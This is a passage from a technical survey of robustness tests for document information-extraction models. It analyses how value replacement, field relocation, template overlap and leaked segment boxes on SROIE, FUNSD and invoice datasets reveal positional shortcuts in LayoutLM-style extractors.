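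Key Drop needs its own matched control. For each key, the tester can delete the same number of other background words at a similar distance from the value.

For each field, a report should give the number of correct, wrong and blank answers, because scoring rules treat blanks differently. For example, of two 2026 benchmarks named *ExtractBench*, the one published in February separates values that a model omits from values that it invents, while the one published in July counts an omitted single value against both precision and recall. Under the July rule, precision and recall are always equal for single-value fields, so comparing them cannot distinguish the effects of deletion from those of distractors. For models that also return the keys, Anvari scores finding the field separately from reproducing its value.

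Values with keys should be separated from values without them one value at a time, because the same field may have a key on one invoice and none on another. *KVP10k* (Naparstek, Azulai and colleagues, 2024) shows how to annotate this split. It links values to their keys across 10,707 public pages and marks "unkeyed" values, such as a date without a "Date:" label, as a separate category.

An overall average can hide a strong dependence on keys. If 60% of the values have keys and deletion lowers recall on those by 20 points, the overall drop is only 12 points. This matters most on receipts such as those in SROIE, where company names and addresses have no keys. Key Drop removes nothing that labels the values without keys, so if their scores fall too, the extractor was affected by the shift in word positions or the loss of other context.

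## Changing field values and where they sit on the page

Xue and colleagues also tested two changes to field values. *Value replacement* substitutes a random value of the same type, such as one date for another, so it alters the text of the values, which shuffles, box shifts and deletions do not. *Value relocation* keeps the text and swaps the positions of key-value pairs. On invoices, replacement lowers LayoutLM's F1 the most of the 14 changes, followed by the global shuffle and then relocation.

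### Both changes on the toy invoice

| Change | Word sequence |
|---|---|
| None | Acme Ltd Invoice No. 4711 Date 03/02/21 Tax 7.00 Total 107.00 |
| Values replaced | Acme Ltd Invoice No. 582033169 Date 14/Mar/09 Tax 12.84 Total 107.00 |
| Pairs relocated | Acme Ltd Invoice No. 4711 Total 107.00 Date 03/02/21 Tax 7.00 |

Xue and colleagues draw replacement dates from 2001 to 2021, in one of four formats, and replacement numbers with 3 to 12 digits. They change the tax within limits and leave the total as it is. Every key is still beside its value, so a person could fill in all the fields as easily as before.

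In the last row, each of the three movable pairs has taken another pair's place. The total is now at the height where the date was, and the tax is at the bottom. "107.00" is no longer the lowest amount on the page or the last word in the reading order, but it still has its key and is still the largest amount. An extractor that looks for the lowest amount on the page would return "7.00".

The paper describes relocation as swapping box locations. BERT receives no boxes, so that swap alone would not have changed its score. But its score fell by 3.4 points, which implies that relocation also changed the text sequence, as in the table.

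### Results on invoices

| Model | Original F1 | Values replaced | Pairs relocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 70.0 | 54.5 | 58.8 |
| BERT | 57.8 | 34.3 | 54.4 |
| RoBERTa | 61.1 | 41.5 | 55.7 |

Replacing field values lowered LayoutLM's average score by 15.5 points, BERT's by 23.5 and RoBERTa's by 19.6. These averages cover seven fields, but two of them, the total amount and the amount due, kept their original values. If the scores for those two did not change, LayoutLM lost an average of 21.7 points on the other five, and BERT lost 32.9.

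LayoutLM's precision and recall imply about 16 fewer correct answers and 13 more wrong ones per 100 values. It therefore tends to return another word from the page instead of leaving the field blank, even though the right value is still next to its key. But it seldom returned the random dates and amounts that the distractor test scattered over the page. LayoutLM seems to need both a key and a familiar-looking value, since it rarely returns a familiar-looking value that has no key and often misses an unfamiliar-looking one next to its key.

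The pattern is different for relocation. LayoutLM loses 11.2 points, while BERT and RoBERTa lose only 3.4 and 5.4, probably because "Total" and "107.00" are still neighbours in the sequence. LayoutLM's lead over RoBERTa shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.1, so about two-thirds of that lead depended on the fields being in their usual places. The full effect may be larger, because about a quarter of the pairs could not be moved. Assuming those pairs were unaffected, LayoutLM would lose up to 15 points if every pair were moved.

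Widening the margins moves every word but lowers LayoutLM's score by only about a point, so the model does not simply memorise coordinates. It probably learns where a field is relative to the rest of the page, for example that totals come below the list of items. This is true of most invoices, so part of the loss from swapping fields comes from layouts that no vendor would use. Swapping the invoice date with the due date produces a believable invoice, but swapping the date with the total puts an amount in the header. A tester should report these two kinds of swap separately, because the believable ones better indicate how the extractor would perform on a new vendor's invoices.

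### Moving the company and address on receipts

Relocation does far more damage on the SROIE receipts, where it moves the company name and address to the bottom.

| Model | Original F1 | Company and address moved | Values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 80.9 | 49.7 | 74.4 |
| BERT | 74.3 | 46.0 | 70.2 |
| RoBERTa | 75.9 | 43.4 | 71.5 |

LayoutLM's F1 falls to 21.6 for the company and 1.7 for the address, the two fields that moved to the bottom of the page. On 74 receipts, 1.7 means it found about one address. The average F1 for date and total, calculated from the published figures, rises slightly from about 86 to 88, even though these fields also moved, up the page.

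This result is the study's strongest evidence of a positional shortcut. Unlike the global shuffle, the move keeps the words of each value in order, so scrambled values cannot explain the loss. It also removes little of the evidence a person would use, since an address is recognisable from its street and postcode anywhere on the page. But both fields were at the top of the training receipts, so few if any examples would have trained the extractor not to rely on position.

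Exact matching probably makes the address result look worse than it is, because an extractor that misses one word of a long address gets no credit for the rest. A word-level score would show whether the extractor found most of the address or missed it entirely.

The shortcut may not depend on the boxes. BERT and RoBERTa, which use only text, lose 28.3 and 32.5 points, close to LayoutLM's loss of 31.2, so they must have learned that the company and address come early in the sequence. LayoutLM could have learned this rule, or that the two fields are at the top of the page, or both, because these positions always coincide in training. A tester could distinguish these possibilities with two more runs, one that moves only the fields' boxes to the bottom of the page and one that moves only their words to the end of the sequence.

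Replacing the values has a much smaller effect. LayoutLM loses 6.5 points in the results table, though the paper's text gives the loss as 5.5. But only about half of the values changed, so if the unchanged ones kept their scores, the loss on the replaced ones was about 13 points, compared with 21.7 on invoices. An extractor that finds the company by its position depends less on the company's name.

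### Later layout models

Some later layout models cope much better than LayoutLM when text moves. In *Do-GOOD*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested five layout models on altered versions of the FUNSD forms. They moved text to parts of the page with little meaningful content in one version and replaced numbers with other numbers in another.

| Model | Original F1 | Text moved | Numbers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
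| LayoutLM | 82.82 | 54.64 | 82.31 |
| LiLT | 88.25 | 68.83 | 87.28 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 89.91 | 81.33 | 89.27 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 90.29 | 84.95 | 90.10 |
| BROS | 88.98 | 84.37 | 89.23 |

LayoutLM loses 28 points when text moves, while LayoutLMv3 and BROS lose about 5. He et al. suggest that BROS benefits from encoding the relative positions of words.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers built a separate test for each model. They shuffled the boxes on a page 30 times, noted which pieces of text the model still labelled correctly, and moved those. Each test therefore somewhat favours the model it was built for, because it moves the text that model can best recognise without its position. However, LayoutLM also did consistently worse than the other models on the tests built for them.

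Changing the numbers in FUNSD lowers every model's score by less than a point. The labels may explain why this differs from the invoice results. FUNSD uses only general labels such as question and answer, so a strange number next to "Invoice No." is still an answer. The invoice extractor also has to distinguish invoice numbers from purchase order numbers, and the form of the number may help.

### Are random values a fair test?

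LayoutLM may fail on the new values because they don't look like those on real invoices. About 30% of the random numbers have ten or more digits, and none contain the letters or hyphens that many vendors use. If the two dates are drawn independently, the due date comes before the invoice date about half the time. The amounts are less of a problem because only the taxes change, and they stay in proportion to the total.

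This objection has some weight because the test invoices come from vendors absent from the training set, so the clean score already reflects the effect of unfamiliar numbering systems. The further drop of 15.5 points comes from values that probably differ more from the training data than one vendor's values differ from another's. Dates are a partial exception. If all the invoices come from the same few years, replacing the dates tests the extractor on years that the clean test leaves out.

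An extractor that used keys to locate values would still find "582033169" after "Invoice No.", however odd the number looks. The result is therefore good evidence that LayoutLM relies on the form of a value, but it doesn't reliably predict how much the model's performance will drop on future invoices.

Testing with substitutes that range from natural values to random strings can show how much of a drop in score comes from unnatural values. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* for models that answer questions about a passage. Where the correct answer was a name, they replaced it throughout the passage and scored the models by exact match. On the TriviaQA dataset, BERT scored 73.4 with the original names, 59.0 with names taken from other answers in the test set, 50.4 with real names from databases and 25.4 with random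 strings. More than half of the total loss appeared only with the random strings. But the model lost 14 points even with natural names, so it had relied partly on the particular names.

The equivalent for invoices is to replace each value first with one from the same field of another real invoice, and then with a random one. If both replacements lower the score by about 15 points, the drop isn't caused by the random values being unnatural. If random values lower it by 15 points but real ones by only 3, their unnaturalness explains most of the drop.

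### Building more plausible substitutes

A tester can replace an invoice number with one from another vendor, which will already have a realistic length, prefix and punctuation. For company names, a tester can use public lists. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023), a study of models that identify relationships between named entities, collected 24,933 organisation names from Wikipedia to use as replacements. Choosing a substitute of similar length keeps the text consistent with its box. *PILOT* (2025) describes a generator of artificial receipts that picks the candidate closest in length to the original field.

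Replacing a value that has no key takes particular care. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) argues against swapping names at random because the name is sometimes the only clue to its type, as in "James won the league". A company name on a receipt usually has no key, so its replacement has to be recognisable as a company.

The new values also have to agree with one another. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) lists checks that an automated system can apply to extracted invoices: the items should add up to the subtotal, the tax and total should be consistent, and the invoice date should come before the due date. A tester can use the same rules to build the substitutes:

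1. Multiply all the amounts on the page by the same factor. With a factor of 2.4, the tax on the toy invoice becomes 16.80 and the total 256.80. This also makes it possible to replace the total.
2. Move all the dates by the same number of days, so that the time allowed for payment stays the same. Change the date format in a separate test.
3. Change every occurrence of a value, including a total that the invoice repeats in words.
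4. Check the sums again after rounding.

These precautions matter more for models that use one value to work out another. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Recognition to Reasoning* that models reading receipts from images, particularly Gemini-3-Pro, occasionally changed an item's price so that the prices added up to the total. If a tester changes only the total, such a model could get item prices wrong because they no longer add up to the total, not because the new total is unfamiliar.

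Repeated values can cause a similar problem. Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 243 cheques where the labelled amounts in figures and in words differed or one label was blank. When the figures were blacked out in the call that asked for them, GPT-4.1 still returned the same amount for figures and words on 73.7% of the cheques. It may have taken the missing figures from the words, although Choi and colleagues caution that matching answers do not prove this.

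A language model can also write the substitutes. Bevin, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Invoices via Layout-Preserving Content Replacement*, give Gemini 1.5 Flash the text of selected fields and ask for a fictional replacement of the same kind for each. Their program then erases the original text from the image and prints the new text in the same box, reducing the font size until it fits. This method suits extractors that also receive the page image. It doesn't check the arithmetic, so a tester would have to add that step.

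### Combining changes

When Xue and colleagues combined their changes on the invoices, the order in which they applied them made almost no difference. The most damaging of the 364 triples combines the three changes that are most damaging on their own (replacement, the global shuffle and relocation) and lowers LayoutLM's F1 to 25.7.

To interpret such a score, a tester needs an estimate of what the changes would do if they did not interact. The simplest method is to add the separate drops, which gives 70.0 − 15.5 − 14.1 − 11.2 = 29.2. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, use this method to study language models given prompts with unusual grammar and typos. For three changes, their interaction score becomes

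δ = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃) − *d*(combined)

where each *d* is a drop from the clean score. A negative δ means that the combination does more damage than the separate drops predict, and a positive δ means that it does less. Liu and colleagues treat δ only as a description, partly because scores are bounded. An extractor cannot lose the same answer twice, so adding the drops tends to predict too much damage.

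LayoutLM keeps 78% of its score after replacement, 80% after the shuffle and 84% after relocation. If the changes affected answers independently, multiplying these shares gives the score after all three, which would be about 52% of the original, or an F1 of 36.6.

| Combination | Actual F1 | Predicted by adding drops | δ | Predicted by multiplying shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, Global Shuffle, relocation | 25.7 | 29.2 | −3.5 | 36.6 |
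| Replacement, Global Shuffle, Margin Pad | 30.8 | 39.3 | −8.5 | 42.8 |
| Key Drop, Neighbor BG Drop, Neighbor Shuffle | 58.1 | 44.5 | +13.6 | 47.4 |

The two combinations that include replacement do more damage than either method predicts. One would expect this if an extractor can use one cue when another is missing. On the toy invoice, deleting "Total" leaves "107.00" as the amount nearest the bottom of the page, and moving "Total" and "107.00" up the page together keeps them next to each other. An extractor that can use both cues may still find the total after either change alone, but after both changes it has neither cue and could miss the total.

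A small drop from a single change therefore doesn't prove that the extractor doesn't use the cue. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns more generally that shuffling an input to measure its importance can be very misleading for flexible models, such as neural networks, when inputs are correlated. The reading order and the boxes are correlated.

It is unclear how much the margins contribute to the drop in the second combination, because replacement and the global shuffle might together do more damage than their separate drops predict, even with the margins unchanged. Comparing the triple with that pair would show how much the margins add. If the pair scored 40, the margins would account for about 9 points of damage, but if it scored 32, they would add hardly anything. Explaining the result of any triple takes seven runs: three single changes, three pairs and the triple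 itself.

Combining Key Drop, Neighbor BG Drop and Neighbor Shuffle lowers the score much less than either method predicts, because the three changes overlap. The separate losses of 10.9, 8.7 and 5.9 points therefore mostly measure the same dependence on nearby words, and listing them as three weaknesses would count that dependence three times.

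## Deciding whether a drop in F1 shows a shortcut

When a perturbation lowers an extractor's F1, a shortcut is one of four possible explanations. Each has a control that can confirm it or rule it out, and several can be true at once.

| Explanation | Example on the toy invoice | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The change removed information needed for the answer | Without "Invoice No.", "4711" could be any kind of number | Ask a person, or write a simple rule, to extract the fields from the same altered pages |
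| The altered page is unlike any real document | The date stands where the company name should be | Retrain the model on altered pages |
| The scoring failed | The model labels "Acme" and "Ltd" correctly, but the decoder returns "Ltd Acme" | Score the values without regard to word order |
| The model uses a shortcut | The model always takes the lowest amount as the total | Build a test set in which the suspected rule gives wrong answers |

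### The controls in practice

The baseline can be a person or a set of rules. A person should see only what the model receives. If the model does not receive the page image, the person should see a page redrawn from the words and their boxes, with no logo or ruled lines. To save time, the person can check only the fields that the extractor got right before the change and wrong after it. If the person cannot extract 40 out of 100 such fields, those 40 are not evidence of a shortcut.

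A simple rule that scores well on an altered test set can also show that the set is too easy. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) examined a dataset meant to test numerical reasoning in language models. Three hand-written rules got more than 80% of the examples right without arithmetic, largely because phrases such as "more than" nearly always came with the same answer. A distractor test for invoices would have a similar flaw if the extra dates were always in the footer, since an extractor could pass by ignoring the footer.

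An order-independent scorer accepts a value if it contains the right words in any order, so "Ltd Acme" counts as "Acme Ltd". This is too lenient for a date printed as three separate numbers, because their order determines the meaning. It is safer to sort the words by the position of their boxes before joining them, as suggested earlier for shuffled receipts.

Researchers have a similar problem when they delete pixels to find out which ones matter to an image classifier. Accuracy may fall just because the classifier wasn't trained on images with missing pixels, as *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out. To avoid this problem, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) deletes the pixels from the training images too and trains a new model. Retraining can miss redundant inputs, because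 accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone. If a total appears three times on an invoice, deleting one copy and retraining may have no effect even if the original extractor used that copy.

Liu and colleagues use a cheaper version. They continue training a finished model on a small number of altered examples, then test it on both original and altered data. They distinguish three outcomes:

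- *Both scores are high.* The original training data probably lacked variety. On two of their datasets, one model closed more than 90% of the gap after only 100 altered examples.
- *Neither score changes.* The model cannot adapt to the change, at least with that much training. This happened with misspelled words.
- *The original score falls.* The altered data contradict the original data in some way. A reading comprehension model made up over 60% of its loss on passages with an added distractor sentence, but did worse on normal passages. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence, where the distractor always was.

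The third outcome can be hard to interpret. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that fine-tuning on altered tables made a RoBERTa model perform worse. It conjectures that the model had exploited some patterns found only in the original tables and others found only in the altered ones.

Rebuilding the test set with realistic documents that break the suspected rule can show whether the original extractor uses a shortcut or was only confused by unfamiliar pages. An extractor that follows the rule should fail on these documents, while one that was only confused should do well. Retraining can't separate the two cases, because both extractors will recover if the new training pages have totals in many places, even if one of them had always picked the amount nearest the bottom of the page.

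### A decision procedure

The cheapest checks come first, and only step 4 requires training.

1. Check that the drop is larger than the noise, separately for each field.
2. Give the decoder the correct label for every word on the altered pages. Set aside any value that still comes out wrong, because the decoder or the scoring caused that error.
3. Show a person the remaining fields that the extractor newly gets wrong. Set aside those that the person cannot answer either.
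4. Retrain on altered pages and test on both kinds of page. If the score on altered pages stays low, the model or its training set is probably too weak to use the remaining information. If it rises but the score on normal pages falls, check whether the alteration has introduced a regularity of its own.
5. If both scores are high, test the original extractor on real documents that break the suspected rule and on similar documents that follow it. A much lower score on the first group is evidence of a shortcut. Similar scores suggest that the altered pages were merely unnatural.

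Suppose a tester moves the total to the top of each invoice, and the extractor's accuracy on that field falls from 90% to 50%. The decoder returns every total when given perfect labels, and a person finds 98 out of 100. After retraining, the extractor finds 87% of the moved totals and 89% of the normal ones. The tester then collects 100 real invoices with another amount, such as a deposit, below the total, and 100 without one. If the original extractor gets 55 of the first group and 88 of the second right, it probably relies on the total being the lowest amount on the page. If it gets 84 and 88 right, the test provides no good evidence of this shortcut.

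Whether the shortcut matters still depends on the documents the extractor will process. The tester must also guess the rule before running step 5, so a good result shows only that the extractor doesn't rely on that particular rule.

### Repeated templates in SROIE and FUNSD

In *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks*, Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023) found that 75% of the receipts in the official SROIE test set have layouts that also occur in the training set, so an extractor can score well by remembering a company's template. They grouped the receipts by business, with 1 to 76 receipts per group, and made a new split that kept each group entirely in training or testing.

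FUNSD has no company field, so they compared the questions printed on each pair of forms:

overlap(A, B) = number of questions that A and B share / number of questions on the form with more

They treated forms with an overlap of at least 0.7 as copies of one template, a threshold they chose by checking it against groups they had made by hand. Only 8 of the 50 test forms (16%) shared a template with a training form.

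Laatiri and colleagues then trained 14 models on the official and new splits, averaging the results over four divisions of the remaining documents into training and validation sets. A value counted as correct only if the model labelled all its words correctly. These are the F1 scores of the eight smaller models:

| Model | Input | SROIE, official | SROIE, new split | FUNSD, official | FUNSD, new split |
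|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Text | 92.47 | 81.00 | 61.03 | 55.25 |
| ALBERT | Text | 92.28 | 79.86 | 57.39 | 53.66 |
| RoBERTa | Text | 93.90 | 86.05 | 80.64 | 78.71 |
| LayoutLM | Text, boxes | 94.57 | 84.80 | 86.07 | 85.88 |
| LiLT | Text, boxes | 95.41 | 89.38 | 87.41 | 84.76 |
| LayoutLMv2 | Text, boxes, image | 96.14 | 87.92 | 88.14 | 88.61 |
| LayoutXLM | Text, boxes, image | 94.75 | 87.99 | 85.57 | 85.51 |
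| LayoutLMv3 | Text, boxes, image | 95.11 | 87.86 | 88.81 | 89.07 |

Across all 14 models, the average F1 on SROIE falls from 94.2 on the official split to 85.6 on the new one. (The paper's conclusion gives 96.38 and 88.78, but these cannot be the averages, because only one model scored above 96.38 on the official split.) If 75% of the documents in the official test set use familiar templates, and the unfamiliar templates are as hard as those in the new split, the average model scores about 97 on familiar templates and 86 on new ones. A company that mostly receives documents from known suppliers could reasonably expect a score close to the official one.

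Laatiri and colleagues report average drops on SROIE of 10.5 points for text-only models and 7.5 for models that also use layout. These figures match the smaller models in the table. Including the six larger models changes the drops to 9.6 and 8.0 points, so the advantage of using layout is less clear. LayoutLM leads RoBERTa on the official split but falls behind it on the new one. This fits the earlier finding that LayoutLM loses most of its lead over RoBERTa when fields on an invoice change places.

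The drop on SROIE does not show what the models had memorised, because receipts from one business share a company name, address and layout, and the new split reduces the overlap in all three between training and test data. The text-only models must have relied on familiar words or their order, since they receive no bounding boxes. The new test receipts could also be harder for other reasons. A random split of the same size would show how much the scores vary from one set of receipts to another.

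Scoring may also contribute to the drop in F1. BERT's recall falls from 92.7 to 86.2, but its precision falls much further, from 92.4 to 77.0. Per 100 values, BERT gives about 6 fewer correct answers and 18 more wrong ones. It now returns about 112 answers per 100 values, perhaps because it splits some long addresses into pieces, each of which counts as a wrong answer.

An experiment with electricity bills also found a large effect. According to *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier machine-learning extractor had a precision of 91.86% on the six templates it was trained on and 67.20% on a seventh. This drop may not be typical, since it comes from only one new template.

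The FUNSD result is weaker evidence. The smaller models that use layout lose about half a point on average, and the larger ones gain slightly. BERT loses 5.8 points, but only 8 of the official test forms had a familiar template. For familiar templates to explain the whole loss, BERT would have to score about 36 points higher on those eight forms than on the rest. More likely, the new test forms are also harder for BERT. FUNSD also has a more serious flaw, which no new split can remove because it affects nearly every form.

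### How FUNSD's boxes reveal the answers

FUNSD's annotators drew a box around each block of text and gave the whole block one label, such as question or answer. In the usual experiments, the model has to find these blocks, but its input also uses each block's box as the 2D position of every word in the block. The model therefore receives the boundaries it is supposed to predict.

If someone annotated the toy invoice in this way, the first five words would have these boxes and tags:

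| Word | Box given to the model | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Acme | 80, 60, 260, 90 | B |
| Ltd | 80, 60, 260, 90 | I |
| Invoice | 80, 160, 260, 185 | B |
| No. | 80, 160, 260, 185 | I |
| 4711 | 600, 160, 680, 185 | B |

A model can mark every item boundary correctly by starting a new item when the box changes and continuing the item when it stays the same. It still has to decide whether each item is a question or an answer, but it can do so once per box instead of once per word. In practice, however, an OCR engine draws boxes around lines of text, and a line may contain two items or only part of one.

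We can estimate how much this leak raises F1 from the results in *LayoutMask*. The study trained a separate model for each combination of 1D and 2D positions and averaged the F1 scores over ten runs. "Global" positions number the words across the whole page, while "local" positions restart at 1 in every segment.

| 1D positions | Boxes | FUNSD | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Word | 82.17 | 95.95 | 96.02 |
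| Global | Segment | 91.61 | 96.69 | 96.20 |
| Local | Word | 91.65 | 95.86 | 96.54 |
| Local | Segment | 92.30 | 96.68 | 96.56 |

With global positions, replacing word boxes with segment boxes raises the FUNSD score by 9.4 points. Keeping word boxes but switching to local positions raises it by 9.5 points. This suggests that segment boxes help mainly by showing where each block begins, which a local position of 1 shows just as clearly, rather than by describing the layout better.

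The blocks in CORD also match the labelled items, but most are short, so their boundaries are easier to find without using the blocks. In SROIE, most addresses and a few company names span several lines, so segment boxes give less information about where a value ends.

### EC-FUNSD

In their 2026 paper, *Unveiling the Deficiencies of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models*, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt FUNSD to remove the leak, using the same 199 forms for the new dataset, EC-FUNSD. Two annotators first corrected the words and boxes and split every multi-row block into single-row segments, as an OCR engine would. They then marked the items by meaning, so a paragraph that FUNSD had divided into two answers became one answer. An item can now cover several segments, and a segment can contain several items.

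| Dataset | LayoutLMv3, base | LayoutLMv3, large | GeoLayoutLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUNSD | 90.85 | 91.70 | 91.10 |
| EC-FUNSD | 82.30 | 83.88 | 83.62 |
| Drop in points | 8.55 | 7.82 | 7.48 |

The models were trained and tested on the same dataset, so unfamiliar input does not explain the drops. Variation between runs does not explain them either, because an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), reports standard deviations of about 0.2 points over three runs. The changed labels can explain only part of the loss, because 8,207 of FUNSD's 8,529 items are also in EC-FUNSD, and a system that returned FUNSD's items perfectly would score about 97 on EC-FUNSD.

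Some of GeoLayoutLM's 7.48-point drop may come from losing its image input. Its image features are available only for whole blocks, which many items in EC-FUNSD no longer match, so Zhang and colleagues switched off its image branch for that dataset. LayoutLMv3 does not have this problem, and its drop is about as large.

The three models lose only 1.2 to 2.3 points on a second task, linking questions to their answers. Item boundaries presumably matter less when the model only has to decide which items belong together.

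### Separating reliance from lost information

Zhang and colleagues also changed the boxes in two ways, first only in testing and then in training as well.

The first change, called a generalisation test, replaces segment boxes with word boxes. The second, a robustness test, imitates scanning and OCR errors. It cuts each segment at random points, rotates each piece by up to 5 degrees, and moves its edges by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 to 20 pixels.

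| Model and dataset | Original boxes | Word boxes, testing only | Word boxes, also in training | Distorted boxes, testing only | Distorted boxes, also in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 base, FUNSD | 90.85 | 22.75 | 81.06 | 61.41 | 83.22 |
| LayoutLMv3 large, FUNSD | 91.70 | 19.92 | 83.23 | 60.67 | 85.58 |
| GeoLayoutLM, FUNSD | 91.10 | 19.47 | 81.70 | 90.12 | 90.53 |
| LayoutLMv3 base, EC-FUNSD | 82.30 | 50.53 | 79.74 | 64.03 | 77.84 |
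| LayoutLMv3 large, EC-FUNSD | 83.88 | 42.48 | 83.25 | 69.36 | 81.19 |
| GeoLayoutLM, EC-FUNSD | 83.62 | 38.04 | 82.38 | 82.93 | 82.75 |

On FUNSD, word boxes lower the base LayoutLMv3's score by 68.1 points. Retraining recovers 58.3 of these points, so the words and their boxes still contained enough information for most of the answers. The leaked boundaries had raised the original score by roughly the remaining 9.8 points.

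The drop in F1 to 22.75 probably results from a shortcut. If each word has its own box, a model that starts a new item whenever the box changes will treat every word as a separate item. It would then get only one-word items right, and FUNSD's items average 2.9 words. Word boxes are also normal input, because OCR engines commonly supply them.

The same model trained on EC-FUNSD loses 31.8 points, less than half as much, and retraining recovers all but 2.6 of those points. It seems to depend less on shared boxes because they are a less reliable guide in its training data. It still depends on them somewhat, perhaps because many short items fill exactly one segment.

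Distorting the boxes lowers LayoutLMv3's scores by 15 to 31 points but GeoLayoutLM's by at most 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GeoLayoutLM's pre-training, which added very similar noise to the boxes. If so, the result shows that the model tolerates this kind of noise, but other box errors might still lower its scores. The score of 90.12 on FUNSD is also surprisingly high, because cutting up the segments should have removed much of the leak. If the image branch still took its features from the original blocks, those features could have revealed the boundaries.

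Retraining can also lower the score. On the linking task in EC-FUNSD, GeoLayoutLM scores 85.80 when only the test boxes are distorted but 84.12 when the training boxes are distorted as well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the low-quality training data. A low score after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

The third test, called a fairness test, measures recall on the complex items defined earlier, such as paragraphs that span several rows.

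| Model | FUNSD, all items | FUNSD, complex items | EC-FUNSD, all items | EC-FUNSD, complex items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3, base | 91.18 | 83.97 | 84.05 | 53.29 |
| LayoutLMv3, large | 93.76 | 89.10 | 86.65 | 59.53 |
| GeoLayoutLM | 93.31 | 88.46 | 86.84 | 58.79 |

On FUNSD, complex items seem only slightly harder than the rest, because all the words in a paragraph, even a long one, share one box. On EC-FUNSD, the models miss more than 40% of these items. Complex items make up 8% of the dataset, so missing them has little effect on the overall score.

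### Boxes from real OCR engines

EC-FUNSD imitates OCR segments but keeps hand-corrected words and an order in which every item is an unbroken run. FUNSD-r and CORD-r, the relabelled OCR versions of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues used in 2023 to study broken values, retain the OCR system's own text, boxes and order. They contain 199 forms and 999 receipts. The OCR system joins neighbouring words on a row whatever they mean, and it sometimes misses text. (FUNSD-r is not the same as FUNSD-R, a set of 50 other forms that He and colleagues selected because they differ from those in FUNSD.)

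FUNSD-r and CORD-r are closer to real use, but a low score on them has several possible causes. On CORD-r, for example, replacing BIO tags with Token Path Prediction, the word-pair method described earlier, closes about two-thirds of the gap to LayoutLMv3's usual CORD score of about 96.6. Most of the gap seems to come from the tags and the order, although the two scores aren't directly comparable because the usual score counts words and the CORD-r score counts whole items. EC-FUNSD is better for measuring the segment leak alone, while the two OCR-based datasets are better for estimating how a complete system will perform.

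With PaddleOCR, Jiang and colleagues got FUNSD scores of 80.3 for LayoutLMv3 and 71.2 for LayoutMask, slightly lower than those reported earlier for Microsoft's OCR. The larger versions of both models also score lower when Microsoft's OCR segments replace the annotated ones. LayoutLMv3 falls from 92.1 to 84.1 and LayoutMask from 93.2 to 78.1.

The base LayoutLMv3 gets similar scores whichever way the leak is removed. It scores 81.1 with word boxes, 82.3 on EC-FUNSD, and 80.3 to 81.6 with OCR segments, compared with about 90 or 91 on the original FUNSD. The scoring rules differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but a realistic FUNSD score for this model is probably in the low 80s.

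The leak also changes which model looks best. With FUNSD's own segments, LayoutMask scores 10 points higher than LayoutLMv2, which uses word boxes, but with PaddleOCR's output it scores 7.5 points lower. Someone who chooses an extractor by its published FUNSD score could therefore pick one that performs worse on their own scans.

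## Making extractors less dependent on reading order and boxes

Developers can reduce an extractor's dependence on reading order or boxes by changing the position encoding, the decoder, the order in which words reach the model, or the training data. The evidence is strongest for the first two. Most of it concerns word order, with much less on box errors or unfamiliar values.

### Encoding relative positions

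LayoutLM receives the absolute coordinates of each box. BROS, the model by Hong and colleagues, receives the differences between boxes instead. They enter in the attention step, where the transformer scores each pair of words to decide how much word *j* contributes to the new vector for word *i*:

score(*i*, *j*) = **q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ + **q**ᵢ · **b**ᵢⱼ

The first term is the standard one, with **q**ᵢ and **k**ⱼ computed from the current vectors of the two words. The second adds their relative position:

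**b**ᵢⱼ = Σ W_c f(xᵢ − xⱼ, yᵢ − yⱼ)

The sum runs over the four corners *c* of the boxes, f turns each difference into sine and cosine values, and each W_c is a learned matrix. Using all four corners also shows the model how the boxes differ in size. On the toy invoice, the differences are:

| Pair | Left edges | Right edges | Top edges | Bottom edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Total" and "107.00" | −520 | −540 | 0 | 0 |
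| "Tax" and "7.00" | −520 | −535 | 0 | 0 |
| "Total" and "7.00" | −520 | −510 | 60 | 60 |

The two correct pairs look almost the same, so what the model learns from one should carry over to the other. If a vendor prints the total line 500 units higher, the first row of the table does not change, but LayoutLM would receive Y[260] instead of Y[760]. The encoding does not help when an OCR engine misplaces a single box, because the error changes all the differences between that box and the others.

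To test the effect of word order, Hong and colleagues shuffled the text blocks of FUNSD. They also made two sorted versions, one by the top edge of each block (row by row) and one by the left edge. Sorting the toy invoice by left edge would give "Acme Invoice Date Tax Total Ltd No. 4711 03/02/21 7.00 107.00". All the scores below use a decoder that links words directly, so the words of a value do not have to be next to each other in the input.

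| Model, base size | Original order | Sorted by top edge | Sorted by left edge | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 78.47 | 55.47 | 34.02 | 33.89 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 78.16 | 62.37 | 52.08 | 40.77 |
| BROS | 81.61 | 77.42 | 77.16 | 76.94 |

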